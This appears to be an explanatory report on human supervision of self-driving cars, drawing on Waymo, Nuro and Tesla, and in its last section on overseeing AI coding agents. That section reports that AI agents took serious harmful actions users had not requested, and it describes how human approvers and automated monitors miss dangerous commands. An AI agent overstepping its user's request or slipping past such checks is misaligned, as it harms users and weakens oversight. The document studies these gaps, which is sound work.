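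The main weakness of a safety case is that the company usually writes it. Its engineers decide which hazards to include and how much evidence is enough, and they may want to launch soon. Independent reviewers can challenge the argument, but they may miss the same problems the engineers missed. A useful safety case therefore lists in advance the events that would prove it wrong, and the company reopens it when one of them happens.

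### Waymo's record without operators

Waymo has by far the most evidence on driving without an operator. It publishes crash rates for "rider-only" miles, which include trips without passengers, using a method from peer-reviewed papers by its own researchers. One of these papers, published by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, the paper found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had.

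Waymo's figures through June 2026 cover nearly five times that distance, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The rates are per million miles. The intervals are approximate, calculated from the number of crashes the figures imply.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
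| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not uncertainty in the human rate. The first interval is wide because it is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts.

The benefit varies a lot by type of crash. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. They had seven with pedestrians instead of 93, and nine with cyclists instead of 65. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169. Waymo counts these crashes regardless of fault, and its software has limited ability to prevent a distracted driver from hitting the car from behind. For head-on crashes that deployed an airbag, Waymo had nine instead of 13,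 too small a difference to be statistically significant.

The human benchmark covers passenger vehicles on similar roads in the same counties and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing a fleet's crashed cars with the number of human crashes would make the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is.

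Waymo also raises the benchmark for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that people never report to the police. That estimate is national and may not fit every city, but the reduction would still be about 74% without the adjustment. The serious-injury figure is more sensitive to missing data. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks them as unknown if it can't get the report. If it had missed three, the reduction would be 90% instead of 95%.

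Another objection is that the average human driver is too low a standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. The reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo partly addressed this by comparing insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. Nobody has published an equivalent comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

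Waymo paid for or took part in most of this research, but outsiders can check much of it because companies have to report crashes to NHTSA and Waymo publishes its mileage and the list of crashes it used. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across every company that reports to NHTSA. Its results are consistent with the large reduction at intersections, although the mix doesn't show how often crashes happen.

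Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, and that catastrophic crashes are rare. The published comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little to compare, and none of the cities it covers gets much snow. The evidence is strong that Waymo's fleet has been in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been on the same city streets, but it can't be extended to other roads, other companies or deaths.

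### Faults that crash rates miss

A car can repeatedly do something dangerous without hurting anyone, and those incidents won't appear in its crash rate. In 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses. In one case, a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. NPR reported that NHTSA opened an investigation and considered it very likely that similar incidents had happened before. That December, Waymo announced a voluntary recall, which meant updating the software while the cars stayed in service. The company said nobody had been injured.

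Waymo had already tried to fix the fault with an update in November. According to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, the school district counted at least five more violations after that, and the recall was the company's fourth in two years. Any driver knows the rule, and an operator would have expected that a child might step out from behind a bus.

Waymo had a similar problem on freeways. On 5 November 2026, three of its driverless cars entered an active construction zone in the San Francisco area. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. The California DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" and said similar incidents had occurred in May (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in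 California*). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, but it suspended freeway rides everywhere and kept testing on freeways with operators behind the wheel.

If Waymo followed its own process, this software had passed its safety review. Waymo either underestimated the problem with construction zones in that review or accepted the risk. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports that Koopman called the incidents concerning and welcomed the ban as a firmer response than regulators had given before. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco said that the cars remain safer than human drivers but often can't understand context. Both can be right, because cars with a low injury rate on city streets can still have a serious fault near construction zones.

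Putting operators back in the cars was a sensible response. The decision to remove them applies to particular roads and conditions, and a company can reverse it for some of these while it keeps driving without operators elsewhere.

### How Nuro removed its operators

Nuro, a Californian developer of driving software, shows how a company can remove operators in stages. It supplies the software for a robotaxi service that Uber plans to run with Lucid cars. Uber sold its own self-driving division after the Tempe crash.

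| Date | Who was in the car | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A human driver | Driving by hand on public roads |
| December 2025 | An operator | Supervised automated driving |
| April 2026 | An operator and Uber employees | Test rides through the Uber app |
| 24 November 2026 | Nobody | Announcement of driverless tests in four Bay Area cities |
| Next | Uber employees | Rides without an operator |
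| Planned for early 2027 | Paying passengers | Public service |

The early dates come from Bloomberg Government's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025) and Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*. The date of the employee rides comes from The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi*.

Nuro needed a permit from the California DMV to test with nobody in the car. InsideEVs' *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Get California Permit That Tesla Hasn't Even Applied For* dates the permit to April 2026, and Engadget dates it to May. The permit covers testing in two counties, at speeds up to 45 mph, by day or night, according to Electrek. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, gave Nuro a separate permit to carry people with a safety monitor on board. Six companies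 are allowed to test without a driver in California, according to Infobae's *Uber empezó a probar robotaxis sin nadie al volante* (2026).

A permit does not prove statistically that a car is safe. Fredly reports that the state requires 50,000 test miles in each phase before deployment. By the 3/r rule, 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that the car crashes less than once every 17,000 miles, approximately. Human drivers have a reported crash about once every 526,000 miles, so a car could complete the required miles without a crash and still crash about 30 times as often as they do. The requirement can catch very poor software, but the case for removing the operator has to rest mostly on other evidence.

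Nuro's other evidence includes large-scale simulations and closed-course tests in Las Vegas, where the cars drove with nobody on board while pedestrians crossed and other road users failed to give way. Uber said in 2025 that Nuro would build a safety case covering "dozens of categories", according to Engadget's *Uber and Lucid's robotaxis will debut in the Bay Area in 2026*. These are the right kinds of evidence. But press accounts of the November announcement give no supervised mileage, failure rates or test results, so outsiders can't judge how strong the safety case is.

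They also can't tell how much of the supervised driving still counts as evidence. Infobae reports that the cars now driving without operators have newer hardware and software than those that had one. The new versions may well be better, but Nuro would have to show that the earlier results still apply, for example by rerunning the old tests on the new cars. Adding miles across versions raises the same problem, which matters most when the operator is removed.

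Mileage alone will not show before the public launch whether the cars are safe without an operator. If 100 cars each drive 100 miles a day, they will cover about 1.3 million miles between the announcement and the end of March 2027. That is less than the 1.6 million crash-free miles needed to show that they match the human rate of reported crashes. The fleet would need 75 years to drive 275 million miles.

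The argument for going ahead is that small steps limit the harm if the company is wrong about the cars' safety. If the cars were ten times as deadly as human drivers, the chance of a death in their first 50,000 miles without an operator would still be only about one in 180, and engineers might discover the fault from near misses before the fleet drove much further. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot schemes and regulations that change with the evidence for a similar reason. Small steps limit the harm only if the company looks hard for signs of danger and is willing to stop, since the risk rises with every car it adds.

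Nuro had planned to open to the public by the end of 2026. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Chapin, said the company needed more time to refine the product and get the last permits. In Houston, where Uber and Nuro plan to open later in 2027, the test cars still have operators.

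## Promised autonomy and the people still supervising

Nuro postponed its public launch by a few months, which is a short delay in this industry. Tesla, Waymo and Cruise announced dates for driverless services and missed several by years. When a service opened, someone was often still watching the cars from the passenger seat, another car or an office.

### Dates and outcomes

| Company and date | Promise | What happened |
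|---|---|---|
| Tesla, October 2016 | A car would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
| General Motors, for Cruise, November 2017 | A robotaxi service in dense cities in 2019 | Paid driverless rides began in San Francisco in June 2022, late at night and with about 30 cars |
| Waymo, early 2018 | Driverless rides for the public around Phoenix that year | The service opened in December 2018 with operators behind the wheel. It opened to the general public without them in October 2020 |
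| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to a million trips a day by 2020 | About 64,000 a day in January 2026 |
| Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020, and about 1,500 on the Texas register in November 2026 |
| Tesla, October 2024 | Production of the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, before 2027 | Public rides in it began in Austin, Texas, in September 2026 |
| Tesla, January 2025 | A paid service in Austin in June 2025 with nobody supervising | The service opened that month with about a dozen cars, each with a safety monitor |
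| Tesla, 2025 | Robotaxis for half the American population by the end of the year | Rides in Austin, and in the San Francisco Bay Area with drivers |
| Tesla, autumn 2025 | No safety monitors in Austin by the end of the year | Employees rode without them in December, and some members of the public from 22 January 2026 |

Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin* reports 450,000 Waymo rides a week, or about 64,000 a day. That is about 6% of what Waymo forecast for 2020, although Waymo did eventually build the kind of service it had described.

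Cruise launched its robotaxi service about three years late. In October 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the company's robotaxi work in December 2024.

Tesla's forecasts were the furthest off, partly because Elon Musk expected a software update to turn cars that customers already owned into robotaxis, whereas Waymo and Cruise added cars and cities gradually. Tesla still plans to convert customers' cars and now expects the first ones to join its service around the second quarter of 2027, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026).

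In October 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's self-driving work, said he saw a clear path to millions of vehicles "in the coming months" wherever regulators allowed them. MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026) notes that he gave no schedule and named no specific markets. The most Cybercabs Tesla has registered in Texas in one day is 285. At that rate, registering a million would take more than nine years, so the forecast depends on customers' cars. Elluswamy also acknowledged that the main obstacles were still technical. Nobody can reliably predict when an unsolved technical problem will be solved, so there is good reason to give this forecast little more weight than the earlier ones.

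Tesla has done better with promises about the next few weeks. In October it said the Cybercab would reach Dallas in November, and it did. By then the company had a working service and only had to extend it.

### Names for a system that needs supervision

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, so the car's owner has to watch the road the whole time. MundoNow reports 1.74 million active subscriptions, or more than a thousand for every Tesla on the Texas robotaxi register. Most people who supervise Tesla's software are therefore paying customers.

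Tesla introduced the name Autopilot in 2014 and Full Self-Driving Capability in 2016. Its website described a system that could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The California DMV objected in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that cars with these features could not drive autonomously when the advertisements appeared and still could not.

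Tesla's lawyer told the hearing that the company had "clearly and consistently" explained that drivers had to supervise, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). Tesla also argued that the DMV had known about the names for years without acting, and that the case violated its right to free speech, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023) reports.

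The first defence is partly persuasive, since an owner who reads the instructions learns that the car needs supervision. But far more people see an advertisement than read a manual, and the warning has to overcome an impression the company created with the product's name. The complaint about the DMV's delay is reasonable, but the delay doesn't make the names any more accurate.

An administrative law judge found the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. On 16 December 2025, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted the findings but put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to address the name Autopilot or lose its dealer licence for 30 days. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving.

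On 17 February 2026, the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and would keep both licences. Tesla also discontinued Autopilot itself in the United States and Canada, which it did not have to do, according to Carscoops (2026). But four days before the announcement, the company had sued to overturn the finding that it had advertised falsely. In Europe, it has agreed to call its system Tesla Assisted Driving, according to The Standard's *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows* (2026).

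The California case was about advertising, so the DMV didn't have to prove that the names had caused crashes, and its decision is not evidence that they did. The new name is accurate but odd, because it describes a car that drives itself fully while someone supervises it, and "Tesla Assisted Driving" describes the owner's job better.

### Supervision in Austin

Tesla opened its Austin robotaxi service in June 2025 to a small group, mainly influencers and selected customers. An employee sat in the front passenger seat of each car with a finger on a switch that could stop it. The empty driver's seat made the cars look autonomous in photographs, but the employee still had to watch for every mistake.

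In December 2025, Tesla tested cars in Austin with no monitor on board. On 22 January 2026, it began offering the public rides without a monitor. Elluswamy said that a few of these cars would join a fleet that mostly still carried monitors, and that the share without monitors would grow. This was a cautious start, and Waymo had also removed its operators gradually.

Videos soon showed black Teslas following the robotaxis. Electrek concluded that Tesla had just moved its monitors into another vehicle. That may be right, but the videos couldn't prove it. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* reported one rider's guess that the second car was there for "validation", and SlashGear's *This City Is Letting Tesla's Robotaxis Drive Unsupervised* noted that Tesla had not publicly explained the car's presence.

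The purpose of the following car matters because a person in it can prevent a crash only if they can control the car in front. If that person had a stop button, Tesla was still supervising each ride, with a worse view than before and probably at greater expense. If they could only watch and collect evidence, the robotaxi was driving without a human backup on the spot.

By August, monitors had become rare or had disappeared. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reports that an independent tracker logged 170 Austin rides in 54 cars over two weeks, all without a monitor. If those rides were typical, the 3/r rule from the previous section implies that fewer than about 2% of all rides had a monitor. Tesla had promised this for the end of 2025 and achieved it around the following summer.

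Tesla also started rides without monitors in Dallas and Houston in April and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July. In September, it put the Cybercab into service in Austin. The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside it could take over the driving. By 19 November, Tesla's robotaxis served eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*.

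In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla's cars still have drivers who supervise them. Kothari attributes this to California's rules, but they are only part of the explanation. California lets companies remove the driver if they get the right permits, as Nuro did in the spring. InsideEVs reported at the time that Tesla had not applied for one.

The number of working Tesla robotaxis is harder to determine. On 17 November, Texas listed 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymo cars for driverless operation, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Twelve days later, 1,107 Cybercabs alone were registered, but riders had spotted only 518 of them, as Hale (2026) reports in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*. Riders will miss some cars, especially new ones, and a company can register a car long before it carries anyone, so the number in regular service is probably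 between the two.

### One crash every 57,000 miles

In February 2026, several news outlets reported that Tesla's robotaxis crashed about four times as often as human drivers, or even eight or nine times as often. The reports relied on an estimate by Electrek. Tesla had reported 14 crashes to NHTSA since the launch, and Electrek estimated that the fleet had driven about 800,000 miles, which gives one crash every 57,000 miles.

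Fourteen crashes are too few to give a precise rate. Even if the mileage is exactly right, the 95% confidence interval runs from one crash every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000.

The mileage is also uncertain. Tesla said in late October 2025 that the Austin fleet had driven 250,000 miles. Fortune (2026) gives about 700,000 paid miles by the end of November, and the estimate of 800,000 extends that figure to mid-January. If the 250,000 and 700,000 totals described the same cars, those cars would have driven about 450,000 miles in little more than a month. Ethan McKanna, a student who tracked the Austin service through Tesla's app, found 32 cars, usually with fewer than ten in use at once. Ten cars would have had to average about 50 mph around the clock to cover that distance. The two totals therefore probably cover different things, perhaps because one includes another city.

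If the Austin cars had driven 400,000 miles, the estimate would be one crash every 29,000 miles. But paid miles leave out the distance a car drives empty between passengers, and including it would lower the estimated crash rate.

A more serious problem with the comparison to people is that a robotaxi company has to tell NHTSA about bumps that few drivers would report to anyone. In one of Tesla's crashes, a car hit a fixed object at 9 mph. Human drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles, which makes Tesla's rate look nearly nine times as high. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) also uses a figure of one crash every 200,000 miles, which allows for minor crashes that nobody reports and lowers the ratio to 3.5.

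Waymo's record shows how misleading the comparison can be. Electrek counted 1,267 Waymo crashes in NHTSA's data over about 125 million driverless miles, or one every 98,600 miles. If people crash once every 500,000 miles, as the comparison assumes, Waymo's cars crash five times as often. Yet when Waymo compares similar events on similar roads, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Most of the apparent gap must therefore come from counting different events, and the same could be true of some or all of Tesla's.

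Comparing the two companies avoids part of this problem, since both report to NHTSA. Waymo's crash rate looks better, but the difference could be due to chance. Injuries are also easier to compare than bumps. Two of Tesla's 14 crashes caused minor injuries, according to CBS News. Human drivers would have about three injury crashes in 800,000 miles, at the rate Waymo uses as its benchmark. These numbers don't support the claim that Tesla's robotaxis were several times as dangerous as human drivers, but they are also too small to show that the cars were safe.

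Nearly all of those miles also had a monitor on board, and nobody outside Tesla knows how many crashes the monitors prevented. A crash rate similar to that of human drivers would be disappointing with a monitor on board, because the software was about to drive without one.

Tesla withheld its descriptions of the crashes as confidential business information, which made the record harder to judge, while Waymo and other rivals published theirs. NHTSA's data later included accounts of all 17 crashes Tesla had reported by then, according to Samaa TV (2026). The accounts showed that a remote employee had been driving in two of the crashes.

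### Tesla's later figures

In July 2026, Tesla claimed that its cars without monitors had driven 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents", a phrase that lets the company decide which incidents count (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*).

Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, in October, was more informative. It covers 3.1 million miles driven with no employee on board from 22 January to 18 October, about two-thirds of them in Austin. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) compares the main results with Tesla's estimates for human drivers. The last column is based on the assumptions that these estimates are right and that crashes happen independently.

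| Event | Tesla robotaxis | Tesla's estimate for people over the same distance | Chance that drivers with the human rate would have none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with an injury | 0 | 9.1 | About 1 in 9,000 |
| Crash that deploys an airbag | 0 | 4.1 | About 1 in 60 |
| Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | 0 | 0.52 | About 3 in 5 |

The first result is the strongest, but Tesla's method makes it look stronger than it is. Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made first contact. It mentions a crash that this rule excluded, in which another vehicle hit an SUV and threw it into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and a person in the third vehicle went to hospital. The robotaxi seems to have done nothing wrong, but human drivers also get hit while stationary, so the comparison is unfair if the human estimate includes such crashes. If they account for half of that estimate, the chance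 of no counted injuries at the adjusted human rate would be about 1 in 95. That is still fairly good evidence that Tesla's cars injure fewer people in the conditions where they drive.

Having no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists tells us almost nothing yet, because ordinary drivers would more likely than not have had none either.

The conditions were fairly easy, since Tesla kept its robotaxis off motorways and only 113,000 of the miles were in rain. The median speed in 43 robotaxi crash reports was about 1 mph, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Four Cybercab crashes in driverless service happened at 5 mph or less and caused minor damage. Four more happened in faster tests with a driver supervising, and two of those involved injuries. Those tests don't count towards the driverless record, but they give little reassurance about motorways.

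Tesla had reported 15 crashes by March and 43 by November. If the 28 new ones all happened during the 3.1 million miles without monitors, that would be one every 110,000 miles, or about half the rate that Electrek estimated in February. This is only a rough check because the periods don't match exactly. A critical newsletter, Motorhead's *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), argues that crashes have recently increased faster than mileage. Both could be true, since a few bad weeks may barely change a longer average. Cars can also have other faults without injuring anyone, as Waymo's trouble with school buses showed. NHTSA is looking into reports that Tesla's robotaxis exceeded speed limits near schools, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026), although nobody was hurt.

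### How remote assistance works

A self-driving service still relies on human workers when its cars have no operator inside. Waymo employs "fleet response agents" to answer queries that its cars send in unclear situations, such as when a delivery lorry blocks the lane and a worker beside it is waving at the traffic.

1. The car's software recognises that it may need help. It slows down or stops and sends a request to an agent, along with information about the scene.
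2. The agent looks at the scene and answers. A Waymo spokesperson described most requests as "multiple-choice questions", according to *In Senate hot seat, Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate its* driverless taxis, by Blaze Media (2026). In this example, the question might be whether the worker is waving the car past.
3. The software treats the answer as one more piece of information. It can follow the suggestion or reject it, for example because a cyclist has just appeared in the other lane.
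4. If the car goes, its own software steers, brakes and watches for hazards all the way around the lorry.

The car also keeps assessing the scene while it waits, and it may solve the problem before anyone answers. NDTV's *Waymo Reveals Its Driverless Cars Are "Guided" By Remote Workers In Philippines* quotes a 2024 description in which Waymo compares the arrangement to phoning a friend.

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, made the same distinction before a Senate committee on 4 February 2026, saying that the agents "provide guidance" and "do not remotely drive the vehicles". Peña also agreed when Senator Ed Markey asked whether a human being helped the cars through difficult situations. Both statements are accurate. The software steers, but an agent can change what the car does by telling it, for example, that a worker is waving it past.

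The agent can answer wrongly, for instance by missing the flashing lights on a school bus, and the car's software may not catch the error. In this arrangement, the agent also helps only when the car requests it. If the software classifies a pedestrian as a post with high confidence, it sends no request, so no agent looks at the picture. Remote assistance can help when the software registers low confidence, but it can't replace an operator who watches for mistakes the software fails to detect.

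### Remote driving

Tesla's robotaxi service has also used remote drivers, who steer and brake the car themselves instead of advising its software. In July 2025, one of its cars stopped on an Austin street and would not move. The safety monitor asked for help, and a remote driver took control, gradually sped up and steered left. The car mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence.

That is one of two crashes in NHTSA's data that happened with a remote employee in control. The other was in January 2026. Motorhead's newsletter counts five remote interventions in the latest crash reports. The two crashes show that a remote human is not automatically a safe backup, but they don't show that remote driving is more dangerous than leaving the software in charge, because Tesla hasn't published how often its operators drive without incident.

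Tesla's safety report includes crashes while a remote operator was helping or driving. This is the right choice, because passengers care whether the whole service is safe. But it also means the 3.1 million miles "without an employee on board" may include some that an employee drove remotely.

### Delay, lost connections and distance

Delay matters much more for a remote driver than for an assistant. If the connection adds a quarter of a second between an event on the road and the driver's command reaching the car, the car travels another 3.5 metres at 50 km/h, in addition to the distance it covers while the driver reacts. An assistant who takes ten seconds to respond to a stopped car mostly delays traffic, although a stopped car can be dangerous on a fast road or in front of a fire station.

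A lost connection leaves a remotely driven car without a driver, so its software has to take over or stop the car. If a car loses its connection while waiting for remote advice, its software is still driving but may be unable to continue. Either car can block the road. In July 2026, a member of Congress proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis out of the way of emergency crews (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*).

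Markey mainly objected that some of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. He argued that their information could be out of date, that the connection could be open to attack, and that the company was sending American jobs overseas. Waymo replied that its agents have driving licences and undergo background checks and random drug tests, according to SFist's *Some Waymos Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026).

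Distance adds little delay. Manila is about 11,000 kilometres from San Francisco, and light in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal needs at least 0.11 seconds to get there and back. Real networks are slower, but a person usually takes longer to understand a complicated street scene than the signal takes to travel. An agent's knowledge of American roads matters more, and training can improve it wherever the agent lives.

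The security concern is more serious, but it depends on what a remote worker can do. If remote workers can only answer multiple-choice questions, an intruder could send a bad answer, but the software would still check for collisions. An intruder could bypass those checks by gaining control of the steering. The objection about jobs is political and has no direct bearing on whether the cars are safe.

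### How many cars per person

Peña could not tell the committee how many of Waymo's agents worked overseas. In a letter to Markey later that month, Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000, or roughly one for every 43 cars.

Cruise's figures from 2023 are the best-known earlier example. The New York Times reported that November that the company had 1.5 operations workers per car, who intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. The staffing figure included many workers who didn't answer questions from cars, so it did not mean that each car had its own remote driver. Cruise replied that its cars asked for help every four to five miles, that many of them solved the problem before anyone answered, and that there was one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

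Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, said its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. At 3%, a fleet of 100 cars would need three assistants on average. One assistant for every 15 to 20 cars would provide five to seven, a sensible margin for busy moments. If requests came independently, more than six cars would need help at once only about 3% of the time.

A single event can make many cars request help at once, though. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent confirmation requests at junctions they would normally have crossed unaided. Waymo said afterwards that the surge had delayed its answers and contributed to congestion. If 30 of the 100 cars in the example requested help at once, 24 would have to wait for one of the six assistants. A company therefore needs either enough assistants for the busiest hour or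 cars that can manage without an answer.

A low ratio of staff to cars often supports a company's claim to autonomy. Nobody can watch 43 cars continuously, so Waymo's assistants can't be catching failures across the fleet that the software doesn't report. The software has to drive safely between requests for help. The ratio rules out the idea that people secretly drive Waymo's cars all day, but only the crash record can show whether the software drives safely.

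### A test for claims of autonomy

Words such as "driverless" and "unsupervised" usually describe where people sit. A better way to compare two services is by who has to notice a failure, who can act on it, how quickly, and for how many cars at once.

| Arrangement | Who has to notice | Who can act, and how | How quickly | Cars per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | The owner | The owner, by braking or steering | A second or two, if attentive | One |
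| Test operator in the driver's seat | The operator | The operator, by braking or steering | A second or two, if attentive | One, or fewer with a two-person crew |
| Tesla safety monitor in the passenger seat | The monitor | The monitor, mainly by stopping the car | A second or two, if attentive | One |
| Person in a following car | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Probably one or fewer |
| Waymo remote assistant | The car's software | The software, using the assistant's advice | Seconds or longer | About 43 |
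| Tesla remote driver | Not fully disclosed; the monitor called for help in one case | The remote driver, by steering and braking | Depends on the connection and on how soon the driver joins | Not published |

The first column of answers matters most. In the first three arrangements, a person may still prevent a crash when the software fails to detect its own mistake. With Waymo's assistants, the software has to handle every urgent failure itself and detect when it needs help with the others. A company that moves from a monitor to remote assistance therefore removes the person who could notice a failure the software misses, even if it employs just as many people afterwards.

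Supervision can also differ within a single company on the same day. In November 2026, passengers using the Tesla app could get a Cybercab that nobody on board could steer in Austin, or a car with a supervising driver in San Francisco.

The test will soon apply to private buyers too. Teslarati reports that Tesla has begun inviting selected customers to buy a Cybercab for personal use, with the first deliveries planned for December in Texas. An owner who notices the car making a mistake will have no steering wheel or brake pedal. Before the first delivery, Tesla should say what the owner can do instead and whether anyone else will be watching the car.

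## What this shows about human oversight of other learning systems

Supervision only makes a machine safer if the supervisor can do something useful about its mistakes, which may be hard for the owner of a Cybercab. The experience of self-driving cars suggests five conditions for useful supervision:

- The failure is visible to the supervisor.
- There is enough time to respond.
- The supervisor has the skill and authority to act.
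- Failures happen often enough to sustain the supervisor's attention.
- Someone checks the supervisor's performance.

Small weaknesses in supervision add up. A supervisor who notices 90% of failures, has enough time to deal with 90% of those, and responds correctly in 90% of the cases where there is time will successfully handle about 73% of all failures. In Tempe, Vasquez had a working brake and probably enough time to use it, but she wasn't looking at the road, and Uber wasn't monitoring her attention.

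Checks on the supervisor matter most when failures are rare, because rare failures make it harder to stay alert and nobody wants a system to fail more often just to fix that.

### Coding agents

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write software and run commands on a computer, for example to install a tool or delete a file. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, was set up to ask the user's permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users clicked "approve" so often that many stopped reading the requests closely. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this problem "approval fatigue".

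Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's requests to run commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and approving them is correct, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks. A plan is easier to understand than a technical command, and users may reject one because they want something different. So people still object when they have an opinion about what they are reading.

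Supervision also changes with experience. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports figures from an earlier Anthropic study. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without asking for any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it works, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Anthropic says in the study, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some of them may just be changing a default setting they never liked.

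These figures have the same weakness as takeover counts. An experienced user who approves everything may have learned which tasks are safe, or may have stopped paying attention. To tell which, someone has to plant failures and count how many of them users catch.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no harm. The company gave the same commands to its "auto mode", an automated check that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The table is based on the totals Anthropic published.

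| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89%. Using both would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, but they caught six. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people too. Templeton's hope that a supervisor's errors will be roughly independent of the machine's doesn't hold here.

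Testers also did worse later in a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Still, the decline is what we would expect from vigilance research.

Readers have good reason to be careful with these results, because Anthropic sells the product and used the study to justify making auto mode the default. A developer protecting a real project might also do better than the testers, who had no code of their own to lose. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The study also reports no false-alarm rate. A buyer needs that as well as the 89%, because a check that blocked every command would score 100%.

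Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users chose the mode themselves, and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work.

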